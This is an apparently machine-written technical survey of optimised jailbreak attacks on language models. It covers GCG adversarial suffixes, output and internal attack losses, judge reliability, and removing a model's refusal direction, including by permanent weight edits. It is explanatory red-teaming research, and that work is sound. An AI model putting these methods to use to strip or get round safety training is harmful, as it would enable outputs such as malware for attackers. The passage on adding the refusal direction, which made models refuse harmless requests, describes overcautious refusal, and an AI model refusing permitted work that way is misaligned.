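# Attack losses on the internal representations of language models

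## How optimised attacks on language models are built and scored

Companies that publish chat models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for working malware. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, using role-play and invented scenarios. In an optimised attack, a search program writes the prompt. It tries many variants, computes a number called the attack loss for each, and keeps the variants with a low loss. Most published attacks use an output loss, which depends on the probability that the model's answer opens with a phrase the attacker chose, typically an agreement such as "Sure, here is". An internal loss depends instead on vectors or attention patterns that the model computes while producing its answer. Researchers use both kinds to test whether a model's safety training withstands these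 attacks.

### One prompt through a transformer

The chat models in these experiments are transformers. Before the model processes a prompt, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. As Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, system instructions come before the user's message in the prompt, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn comes after it. The user, and so the attacker, controls only the message.

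Each token then becomes an embedding, a vector whose values come from training. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the now usual description of what follows. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the output of all the layers so far. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has a compact equation for this. With an index $i$ for the position and $\ell$ for the layer, it reads

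$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{FFN}_i^{(\ell)}$$

The vector $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at position $i$ and layer $\ell$. Information moves between positions only in the attention term. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write each attention head as a weighted sum over the vectors at position $i$ and all earlier positions. These weights form the attention pattern. The feed-forward term (FFN) uses only the vector at position $i$. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 such vectors.

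After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the vector at the final position $n$ (the step LN, for layer normalisation) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_n^{(L)})\big)$$

The model appends one token, the likeliest one under the greedy decoding that attack experiments commonly use, and the process repeats.

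Attention in these models passes no information from later positions to earlier ones. The last input position is therefore the only one with access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* points out, which makes it a natural place to read an activation. For the same reason, text that an attacker adds after a request can't change the activations at the request's own tokens, only those from the added text onward.

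### What changes, what counts and how to search

Building an attack requires choosing what the attacker may change, a loss, and a search method. Usually the attacker leaves the request as it is and searches for an adversarial suffix, a block of tokens that follows it. An embedding-space attack alters the input vectors directly, so they need not correspond to real tokens. This gives the search far more freedom, but the result cannot be typed into a chat window.

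Researchers can vary the loss and the search separately. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) keeps an existing search and runs it with internal losses. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) adds the same internal term to two different searches, one guided by gradients and the other a genetic algorithm that starts from handwritten jailbreaks. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes both the output loss and the way the search ranks tokens. Because an attack's success rate depends on both its loss and its search, comparing two attacks isolates the effect of their losses only when they use the same search with the same budget.

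Attacks also differ in the access they need to the model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters; black-box attackers, who can only send queries; and transfer attackers, who have no access during the search and must reuse a prompt made on another model.

### The standard output loss

Write $q$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix and $y^\star = (y^\star_1, \dots, y^\star_M)$ for the tokens of the target opening. In the form that Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, give it, the loss of Zou and colleagues is

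$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p\big(y^\star_m \mid q \oplus s,\; y^\star_{1:m-1}\big)$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability of one target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. If a ten-token opening has probability 0.5 at every token, the loss is about 6.9. At 0.9 per token it is about 1.05, and it would reach zero if the model were certain to produce the opening.

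The formula scores only the opening of the model's answer. Zou and colleagues considered a target that spells out the harmful answer in full, but rejected it because it prescribes a single answer where many would do and ties the suffix to a single request. They reasoned that a model that has begun to agree will probably continue. They also have the target repeat the request ("Sure, here is how to ..."), because a bare "Sure" would let the search succeed with a suffix that changes the subject.

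### One step of GCG

Zou and colleagues introduced this loss together with a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG deals with the difficulty that tokens are discrete, so an attacker can only swap one token for another, not adjust it slightly in a useful direction as with an image. Cakar and colleagues put the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 at about 128,000 tokens, which gives a 20-token suffix more than 2.5 million possible single swaps. Checking them all would take a forward pass for each.

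GCG estimates first and checks afterwards. Xu and colleagues derive the estimate from a first-order Taylor approximation. If $e_i$ is the embedding now at position $i$ and $e_v$ the embedding of a candidate token $v$, then

$$\mathcal{L}(e_v) \approx \mathcal{L}(e_i) + \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}(e_v - e_i)$$

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient at every suffix position, and estimating the effect of each candidate swap then takes only a dot product. The estimate is rough because the linear approximation holds only near $e_i$, and other tokens' embeddings may not be near it. GCG therefore uses the estimate to shortlist promising tokens for each position. It picks a random batch of single swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each to get the true loss, adopts the best swap and repeats the process. The published procedure does not check whether the best swap improves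 on the current suffix, so the loss can rise between steps. Cakar and colleagues therefore report results for the suffix with the lowest loss in the whole run.

The search method strongly affects an attack's success even when the loss stays the same. AutoPrompt, an older method, differs from GCG mainly in choosing one position in advance and trying swaps only there. With the same number of evaluations per step, Zou and colleagues got Llama-2-7B-Chat to output exact target strings in 57% of cases with GCG and 3% with AutoPrompt. GCG is slow, though. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100 processor for a single test case against a model with 7 billion parameters.

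### Reading the loss from inside

To turn this into an attack on internal representations, replace $\mathcal{L}$ and leave the rest alone. The simplest loss in Cakar and colleagues takes one activation, at layer $\ell^*$ and position $p$, and measures how far it extends along a fixed vector $d$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}(s) = \left(\frac{h_p^{(\ell^*)}\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert}\right)^2$$

Here $d$ is the refusal direction, the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The formula contains no target phrase or output probability. The attack backpropagates the gradient from layer $\ell^*$ to the suffix embeddings, then builds the shortlist, forms the batch and chooses a swap as before.

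Activations partway through the network already contain a good deal of information about the answer. Najmuldeen and Mousavi used versions of Llama with early exits, which are small trained modules at layers 15, 18 and 21 of 32 that let the model produce text early. They ran GCG with the ordinary output loss at each exit. On the Llama 3 version, the attack succeeded on 4% of HarmBench requests at layer 15 and 28% at full depth. On the Llama 2 version, it succeeded on 36% at the early exit and 44% at full depth. Depth mattered much more in the Llama 3 version, which is a reason to doubt that any one layer is the right place to compute a loss in every model.

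GCG needs gradients, and therefore white-box access, whichever loss it minimises. If a commercial service returns token probabilities, an attacker without gradients can still compute an output loss and search by trial and error. An internal loss cannot be computed without the model's activations, so the attacker has to optimise a suffix on an open model and hope that the resulting text also works on the target model.

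### Judges

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge can be a person, a list of phrases or another language model, and the choice of judge can greatly change the rate.

Phrase matching takes the least compute of the scoring methods. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows Zou and colleagues, lists about thirty strings, among them "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". An answer that contains none of them counts as a success. A full answer that warns the request is illegal therefore counts as a refusal, and gibberish counts as a jailbreak. The second error matters more for optimised suffixes, which can make a model produce gibberish without making it comply. Cakar and colleagues scored the same outputs in several ways. For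 harmful requests with no suffix, the success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat was 39% by phrase matching and zero by the HarmBench judge. For one of their internal losses, the rates were 91% and 1%.

A classifier judge is a language model that receives the answer, usually with the request, and returns a verdict. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B for this. Under their rules, a clear attempt counts as a success even if, for example, the code has bugs, but a vague or minimal answer does not. The refusal-phrase list matched human labels on 69.9% of completions, a GPT-4 judge on 88.4% and their own classifier on 93.2%. The labels followed the same rules as the classifier, which gives it some advantage, but its lead over phrase matching is too large for that to explain.

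A judge that agrees with people on most responses can still greatly overstate an attack's success rate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports false positive rates separately because false positives directly inflate the measured success rate. Suppose an attack on a well-defended model truly works on 1% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of real successes but also counts 10% of failures as successes. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99%, or nearly 11%, and almost all of the reported successes are false positives. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge had far fewer false positives there but agreed less with people overall.

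Judges can also miss harmful answers. Huang and colleagues found that theirs missed some written in foreign languages or in code, so they regard their figures as lower bounds. Some researchers add a separate check for nonsense. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), for example, counts a completion as a jailbreak only if it passes a coherence screen. The choice of judge can also change which model appears more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses a jailbreak that a rule-based judge scored as 24% successful on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% and 36%.

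### Test sets

The two most widely used collections of requests are AdvBench and HarmBench. Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, which has 500 harmful strings for the model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. Most later work uses the instructions, but many of them are near-duplicates, and Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours after removing these. Their HarmBench has 510 behaviours, of which 400 are text-only. Of those 400, 200 are plain requests, 100 come with a passage of context and 100 ask for copyrighted text. They also fixed the length of the answer at 512 tokens, after finding that length alone could change success rates by up to 30% under phrase matching.

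Optimisation takes a lot of compute, so many experiments use a fraction of these sets. Najmuldeen and Mousavi took 50 behaviours from each. With 50 behaviours, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a difference of that size between the success rates of two losses is weak evidence that one is better.

### One suffix or many

The simplest experiment makes a new suffix $s_i$ for each request $q_i$ and tests it only on that request. A universal suffix has to work on many requests. Zou and colleagues produced one by optimising the sum of the losses over 25 requests, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat it succeeded on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search. Huang and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. They make 50 suffixes, each on a single request, and keep the one that works best across all 50 requests.

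A suffix transfers if it works on a model that was not used to optimise it. This is separate from universality, which is about whether a suffix works across many requests. The suffix that Zou and colleagues optimised on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5, 29.1% to GPT-4 and 1.8% to Claude 2, all 2023 models. Transfer improved over the first half of the optimisation and then declined, which suggests that the suffix was overfitting to the source models.

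Best-of-N scoring gives the attacker several tries. With $R$ requests, $N$ suffixes and a judge $J$ that returns 1 or 0, the score is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best-of-}N} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\;\max_{j \le N}\; J(q_i, s_j)$$

so a request counts as broken if any suffix breaks it. The score can never be lower than that of the best single suffix in the set, and it is often much higher. Huang and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model so that its internal states during harmful output go off course. One universal suffix succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests, and the best of 50 on 65%. Both numbers are legitimate, but they describe different attackers, one with a single attempt per request and one with fifty. Best-of-N also multiplies the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of harmless answers would, if its errors were independent,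 credit a best-of-50 attack with about 40% success against a model that never once complied.

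## Why a loss on output tokens can misjudge a model's robustness

An optimised attack can fail on a model that has plenty of working suffixes. This can happen if the search misses suffixes with a low loss, or if the loss doesn't rank suffixes that work below suffixes that don't. Inferring robustness from a failed attack therefore assumes that neither has happened. Zou and colleagues tentatively made this inference in 2023, when they took their lower success rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as some evidence that newer models were becoming more robust.

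Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested the search in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), a month before GCG appeared. They used brute force to find prompts that made GPT-2, an older and smaller model, produce a very unlikely continuation, so each test case had at least one known solution. The better of the two attacks, ARCA, solved 11.1% of the cases, and 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens. Success meant producing exactly the tokens that the loss scored, so the failures came from the search rather than the loss.

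Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, had already stated the problem formally for image classifiers. Let $\rho(\theta)$ be the average error of a model with weights $\theta$ when every input takes its worst permitted form, and $\hat\rho(\theta, f)$ the average error when an attack $f$ picks the form. They call the gap the model's obscurity to that attack:

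$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = \rho(\theta) - \hat\rho(\theta, f)$$

No attack can cause more errors than the worst case, so the measured error rate is never higher than the true one. For a language model, $\rho$ corresponds to the share of requests that some suffix would break, and $\hat\rho$ to the attack success rate. Nobody can compute $\rho$ in practice, so Uesato and colleagues suggest the more tractable question of whether the attack would have found adversarial inputs if the model had any.

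GCG with the standard output loss can fail for several reasons. The model might hardly ever use the target phrase, or it may produce the phrase and then refuse or give an empty answer. The gradient may also give the search no useful direction.

### Phrases the model would not use

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, compare the standard loss with an ideal one. If $\mathcal{Y}_q$ is the set of all harmful answers to request $q$, the ideal attack loss would be

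$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ideal}}(s) = -\log \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_q} p(y \mid q \oplus s)$$

There are far too many such answers to add up, so the standard loss uses the probability of the target phrase $y^\star$ instead. That probability is also a sum, over every possible continuation $c$:

$$p(y^\star \mid q \oplus s) = \sum_{c} p(y^\star \oplus c \mid q \oplus s)$$

The two sums overlap only partly. The standard loss counts harmless answers that begin with the target phrase and leaves out harmful answers that begin differently.

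The ignored answers matter most when the model rarely starts an answer with the target phrase. Llama 3, for example, often starts with "Here" but rarely with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues shortened "Sure, here" to "Here" in the targets and reran GCG, the final losses were lower and more attacks succeeded. The model had not changed, so the earlier failures were partly due to the choice of phrase.

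Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found harmful answers even further from the target phrase. Some opened with a refusal and then gave the information anyway. In one run on Llama 3 that they plot, the loss on the target phrase fell at first, then rose again once the model's most likely answer had become harmful. A search guided by that loss alone would have counted the later steps as getting worse. This is a single run, but it shows how a suffix that works can have a higher loss than one that fails.

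### A low loss without a harmful answer

The opposite error occurs when a suffix achieves a low loss but the attack fails. One cause is that the standard loss weights all target tokens equally, although the first token or two largely determine whether the model refuses. For example, if every token in a ten-token target phrase has probability 0.55, the loss is about 6.0 and greedy decoding produces the whole phrase. If the first token has probability 0.01 and the other nine have 0.99, the loss falls to about 4.7, but the model will almost certainly start with a different token.

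Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, call this effect "token shift" and ran a pilot experiment to look for its consequences. They ran GCG for 500 steps with the standard loss, sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps, and measured each suffix's success rate. The most successful suffix overall did not have the lowest loss, and neither did the most successful of the 50 from the final step, whether they scored the answers by phrase matching or with the HarmBench judge.

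The comparison within the final step is the weaker of these results. GCG's candidates at any one step differ from the current suffix by a single token, so their losses are probably close, and a loss can be a fair guide over a whole run even if it misranks near-identical suffixes. The pilot also doesn't show that token shift is the cause. Zhou and colleagues propose giving early tokens more weight, but in their printed formula the weight multiplies each token's probability. After taking the logarithm, this only adds the same constant to every suffix's loss, so it can't change which suffix has the lowest loss. To have the effect they describe, the weight would have to multiply each token's log-probability.

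Zhu and colleagues give stronger evidence because they looked at what the model wrote after the phrase. They sorted failed attacks into direct refusals, incomplete answers (for instance, one that repeats the request and stops) and unfaithful answers, which are off topic or unrealistic. In one unfaithful answer, the model answered a request about planting a bomb as if it were a gardening question. GCG had the following results on their 50 requests with the standard loss and 20-token suffixes:

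| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

The success rates are nearly equal, but the models behaved quite differently. Llama 2 mostly refused, while Gemma 2 hardly ever refused outright and still gave almost nothing harmful. Zhu and colleagues also labelled 800 GCG answers by hand and grouped them by the attack's final loss. As the loss fell, incomplete and unfaithful answers replaced direct refusals, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80% even at low loss.

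A further test removed the search by writing the target phrase into the start of the model's answer, which brings the loss to zero, and letting the model continue. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's. So a better optimiser would not have helped much, at least on these models and by this standard of success. The standard is strict. On Gemma 2, hand labelling gave a success rate of about 10%, compared with up to nearly 40% from existing judges.

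The loss can mislead more on some models than on others. Lengthening the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens generally lowered the final loss. The longer suffix doubled the success rate on Llama 2, from 13% to 26%, but did not raise it on Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2. Scoring only the opening of a response made sense in 2023, when Carlini and colleagues found that a model that began with harmful text would continue with it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers have since trained models to recover from openings like "Sure, here is", though they infer this only from the models' behaviour.

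### Averaging over many requests

The loss for a universal suffix is an average over many requests, which creates another problem. When the loss is based on a target phrase, a request's loss stays above zero even after the suffix works on it. Lowering that loss further counts as much as progress on a request that still fails, so the search can keep reducing the loss on easy requests while neglecting hard ones. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with image classification, where an example that the attack has already solved adds little to the loss.

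They therefore also compute the average over the hard cases only. If $\ell(q, s)$ is the loss of suffix $s$ on request $q$, and $H(s)$ is the half of the training requests on which $s$ has the highest losses, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}}(s) = \frac{1}{|H(s)|} \sum_{q \in H(s)} \ell(q, s)$$

Their method still uses the ordinary average to choose each token swap. It uses the new quantity, together with the average loss and the number of requests whose loss is below a threshold, to decide which suffixes to keep from several short runs. GCG's success rate on Llama 2 rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, but much of that may come from replacing one long run with many short ones. Comparing selection criteria with the short runs in both cases gives better evidence. Picking the final suffix by average loss gave 55.0%, while picking it by the combined criterion gave 78.7%. The better suffixes were apparently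 already in the pool, but selecting by average loss missed them. Some caution is warranted because the caption of one appendix table still describes its standard deviations as placeholders.

### Gradient masking

Even a loss that measures success well can fail to give the search useful gradients. Researchers found this problem with image classifiers, where an attacker changes the pixels slightly to cause a wrong label. A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless for finding such images while the images still exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, since gradients can be more or less informative.

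The best-known demonstration is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven depended on masking. Some of these passed the image through a step with no usable derivative. Others added randomness, so that the gradient from one pass was a poor estimate, or chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The paper gave a workaround for each problem. When a step has no derivative, for example, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient backwards. These workarounds broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

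Uesato and colleagues reached a similar result without analytic gradients. They estimated the slope of the loss by evaluating it at randomly shifted inputs, and their attack reduced one defended classifier's accuracy from 75% to zero. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, kept about 47% accuracy against the stronger attacks in both studies, so some of the robustness in that literature was real. Uesato and colleagues also computed the loss from the classifier's raw scores instead of its probabilities, because the scores respond more linearly to changes in the input. Raw scores are still outputs, whereas an internal loss uses values the model computes earlier.

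Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of masking, such as a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one, or random sampling finding adversarial inputs that a gradient search missed. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, built a counterexample that passes the checks even though its apparent robustness comes from masking.

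In language models, the gradient is a rough guide even without a defence, because the attacker has to turn it into a choice of real tokens. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that this step makes such attacks brittle. Geisler and colleagues measured how much the gradient contributed on Llama 3 by varying how GCG proposes token swaps and, separately, which loss it uses to choose among them. Random proposals did worse than gradient-guided ones, so the gradient helped somewhat. But random proposals with a better loss beat ordinary GCG by a large margin, which suggests that the loss was the bigger problem, at least on that model.

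A defence can deliberately make the gradient less useful to an attacker. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes models so that the gradient of the standard output loss favours swapping in any of 100 rare "trap" tokens. It also trains them to keep the loss high on suffixes that contain those tokens. This is meant to make an attack either stall or end with a suffix that is easy to recognise. On Qwen 2.5 7B, GCG's success rate fell from 28% to zero. It stayed at zero when the attacker excluded every trap token and when the search ran for 4,000 steps.

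All of those adaptive tests used GCG with an output loss, the signal that the defence distorts, so they can't show whether another loss would have found a working suffix. Some evidence does point to a more general effect. The average success rate of handwritten jailbreaks, which need no gradient, fell from 38% to 4% across three models. GCG's success rate on Qwen was still zero when Du and colleagues left out the training term aimed at gradients.

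### Better output losses as an alternative

A better output loss may be enough for an attacker, without looking inside the model. Zhu and colleagues changed only GCG's target phrase. They collected candidate phrases from models without safety training and favoured those that the target model was already fairly likely to produce and, once started on them, tended to continue with a full harmful answer. On Llama 3 with 40-token suffixes, the success rate rose from 16% to 70%. Longer suffixes now helped on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 as well, which suggests that a lower loss had become a better sign of success. They used the same judge to select phrases and score results, but report that the relative gains also held with three other judges.

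Geisler and colleagues gave up the fixed phrase. Their attack samples the model's own answers, has a judge give each a harmfulness score $r(y)$ between 0 and 1, and tries to raise the expected score. It relies on a standard identity from reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid q \oplus s)\big]$$

In practice, Geisler and colleagues subtract the mean score of the other samples from each $r(y)$, so the search makes answers more harmful than average more likely and the rest less likely. The standard loss is the special case in which the only sample is the target phrase. With GCG's other settings unchanged, the new loss raised the success rate on 200 HarmBench requests from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2. Although it has no term for internal states, it also raised the rate from 2% to 23% on a Llama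 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that acts on those states. The judge that guided the search also scored the results, so the attack may have exploited some of its errors, although Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic sign of this in randomly chosen outputs.

Other repairs target refusals directly. Xu and colleagues collect refusals from the model and penalise their probability immediately after the target phrase. If $r_j$ is one of these refusals and $\alpha$ a positive weight, the loss is

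$$\mathcal{L}_1(s) = -\log p(y^\star \mid q \oplus s) + \alpha \log p(r_j \mid q \oplus s \oplus y^\star)$$

Once the phrase appears, the attack switches to penalising whatever harmless continuation the model is currently producing. In an ablation on Llama 2, the success rate rose from 65% to 100% when the refusal penalty replaced an older target template in which the model calls its own output harmful. Because this change both removed the template and added the penalty, the penalty may not account for the whole increase.

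Zhou and colleagues penalise refusal phrases wherever they might occur in the answer. For a list $\mathcal{R}$ of phrases such as "sorry, i cannot", with $r_k$ the $k$-th token of phrase $r$ and $p_{i+k}(r_k)$ its probability at position $i+k$ of the answer, their term amounts to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}(s) = -\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i} \sum_{k} \log\big(1 - p_{i+k}(r_k)\big)$$

They use $\log(1-p)$ because the usual loss with its sign reversed would fall without limit as the probability approached zero, and this term would outweigh the other terms.

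"Refusal suppression" can refer to either of two loss terms, which are easy to confuse. The term from Zhou and colleagues is an output loss based on a list of words, so a model can satisfy it by declining in other words or by changing the subject. The term that Huang and colleagues add to the standard loss acts on an activation along the refusal direction inside the model and uses no list of phrases. Experiments would have to show whether that activation predicts a harmful answer any better than the words do.

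Because the repaired output losses succeed, an internal loss should be compared with a well-chosen target phrase or a judge-based loss under the same search. Beating "Sure, here is" on a recent model may show only that the phrase was a poor target. An internal loss could still have an advantage while every sampled answer is harmless. Geisler and colleagues found that their judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, which gives the search little guidance at that stage, whereas an activation could in principle reflect partial progress. But an activation can also change without any harmful answer following. For example, the internal loss from Cakar and colleagues did well when measured by phrase matching but hardly ever succeeded according to the HarmBench judge.

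## The refusal direction and the evidence that it controls refusal

An internal loss helps an attacker only if the quantity it measures affects whether the model answers. The best-studied candidate is the refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) extracted one from each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it from a model's activations made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later researchers have reproduced both effects, but many of them dispute that refusal depends on a single direction.

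### The difference in means

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded activations at the template tokens that stand between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer. For layer $\ell$ and template position $i$, the difference in means is

$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}}} h_i^{(\ell)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}} h_i^{(\ell)}(t)$$

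where $h_i^{(\ell)}(t)$ is the activation on prompt $t$, and the two sets hold the harmful and the harmless prompts.

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts give $(7,-1)$ and $(3,5)$, and two harmless prompts give $(0,0)$ and $(2,-2)$. The means are $(5,2)$ and $(1,-1)$, and their difference is $r = (4,3)$. Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $\hat r = (0.8, 0.6)$. The dot product with $\hat r$, which measures how far an activation extends along the direction, is 5 and 5.4 for the harmful prompts and 0 and 0.4 for the harmless ones.

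The subtraction captures whatever differs on average between the two sets. Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary as well as in whether the model refuses them, so the vector alone isn't enough to determine what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", and they use the name "refusal direction" only to describe its effect.

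Each combination of layer and position has its own vector, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens would have 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tried each one on 32 further harmful and 32 further harmless instructions. They kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and caused it when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little. Because they selected the vector for the same effects that the main experiments measure, they used separate prompts for those experiments. The procedure relies on several heuristics, and Arditi and colleagues describe the result as an existence proof that such a direction can be found.

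### Removing and adding the direction

Removing the direction, or directional ablation, subtracts an activation's component along $\hat r$:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

In the example, $(7,-1)$ has a component of 5, so the edit subtracts $(4,3)$ and leaves $(3,-4)$, whose component is zero. The edit sets the component to zero even if harmless prompts normally have some other value. Arditi and colleagues apply it at every layer and every position, including the tokens of the answer, so later layers can't restore the component. Anyone who has the model's files can make the change permanent with an equivalent edit to the weights, which stops every layer from writing along $\hat r$.

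The opposite test adds the whole vector, $h' = h + r$, at all positions but only in the layer it came from. The harmless activation $(2,-2)$ becomes $(6,1)$, and its component along $r$ rises from 0.4 to 5.4.

Removing the refusal direction on 100 harmful requests reduced refusals and produced answers that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. Adding it on 100 harmless requests made the models refuse them. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. On three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, nearly all the models with the direction removed scored within the margin of error of the originals. Their scores did drop consistently on TruthfulQA, a test about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, some of which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

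Both effects also appear in Qwen3-14B, a newer model that reasons at length before answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), removing the refusal direction raised the attack success rate from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 94% to 1%. A replication in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found a weaker effect, with removal lowering the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

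### System prompts

The effect of removing the refusal direction also depends on the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the model. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 HarmBench requests, with and without each model's default system prompt. The last column gives the success rate of GCG with a separate suffix for each request.

| Model | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, without | GCG, with system prompt |
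|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |

Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the wording alone doesn't explain the gap. An attacker with the weights can leave the system prompt out, but the Llama 2 results still complicate the claim that the direction controls refusal. With its usual system prompt in place, the model still refused most requests after the direction was removed, so something else must have been producing those refusals.

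### What a suffix does to the direction

Arditi and colleagues also tested an attack that changes the prompt instead of the model. They took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B Chat refuses and ran each one alone, with the same adversarial suffix, which worked on this model, and with a new random suffix of the same length. Then they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction.

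The similarity was high for the bare requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. Appending text was therefore not enough by itself to cause the drop.

Arditi and colleagues traced the drop to the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction. With the adversarial suffix, these heads contributed much less, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. These results come from one suffix on one model with 1.8 billion parameters, which the researchers list as a limitation.

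*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six prompt-based jailbreaks all reduced the similarity between activations and the refusal direction, by up to 83%. But the drop could be a symptom of a successful jailbreak rather than its cause. However the attack works, the activations just before the model answers will probably resemble those for other prompts it answers. To show that the drop causes the jailbreak, an experimenter would have to restore the missing component along the refusal direction during the attack and see whether refusals return.

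Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, ran a test of this kind on a different attack, which writes "Sure, here is" at the start of the model's answer. Kwon took a direction from the last prompt token and added it back at the answer's tokens, which raised refusals on Qwen 2.5 1.5B from at most 7% to 48%. Random vectors of the same length averaged 14%, though one of the 24 reached 60%. The direction therefore has a real effect, but part of that 48% probably comes from simply disturbing the model. In a cruder test, Kwon replaced the entire activation with the average from harmful prompts, and refusals returned in every case, but they also all returned when the average came from harmless prompts.

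### Editing an activation and reaching it with a prompt

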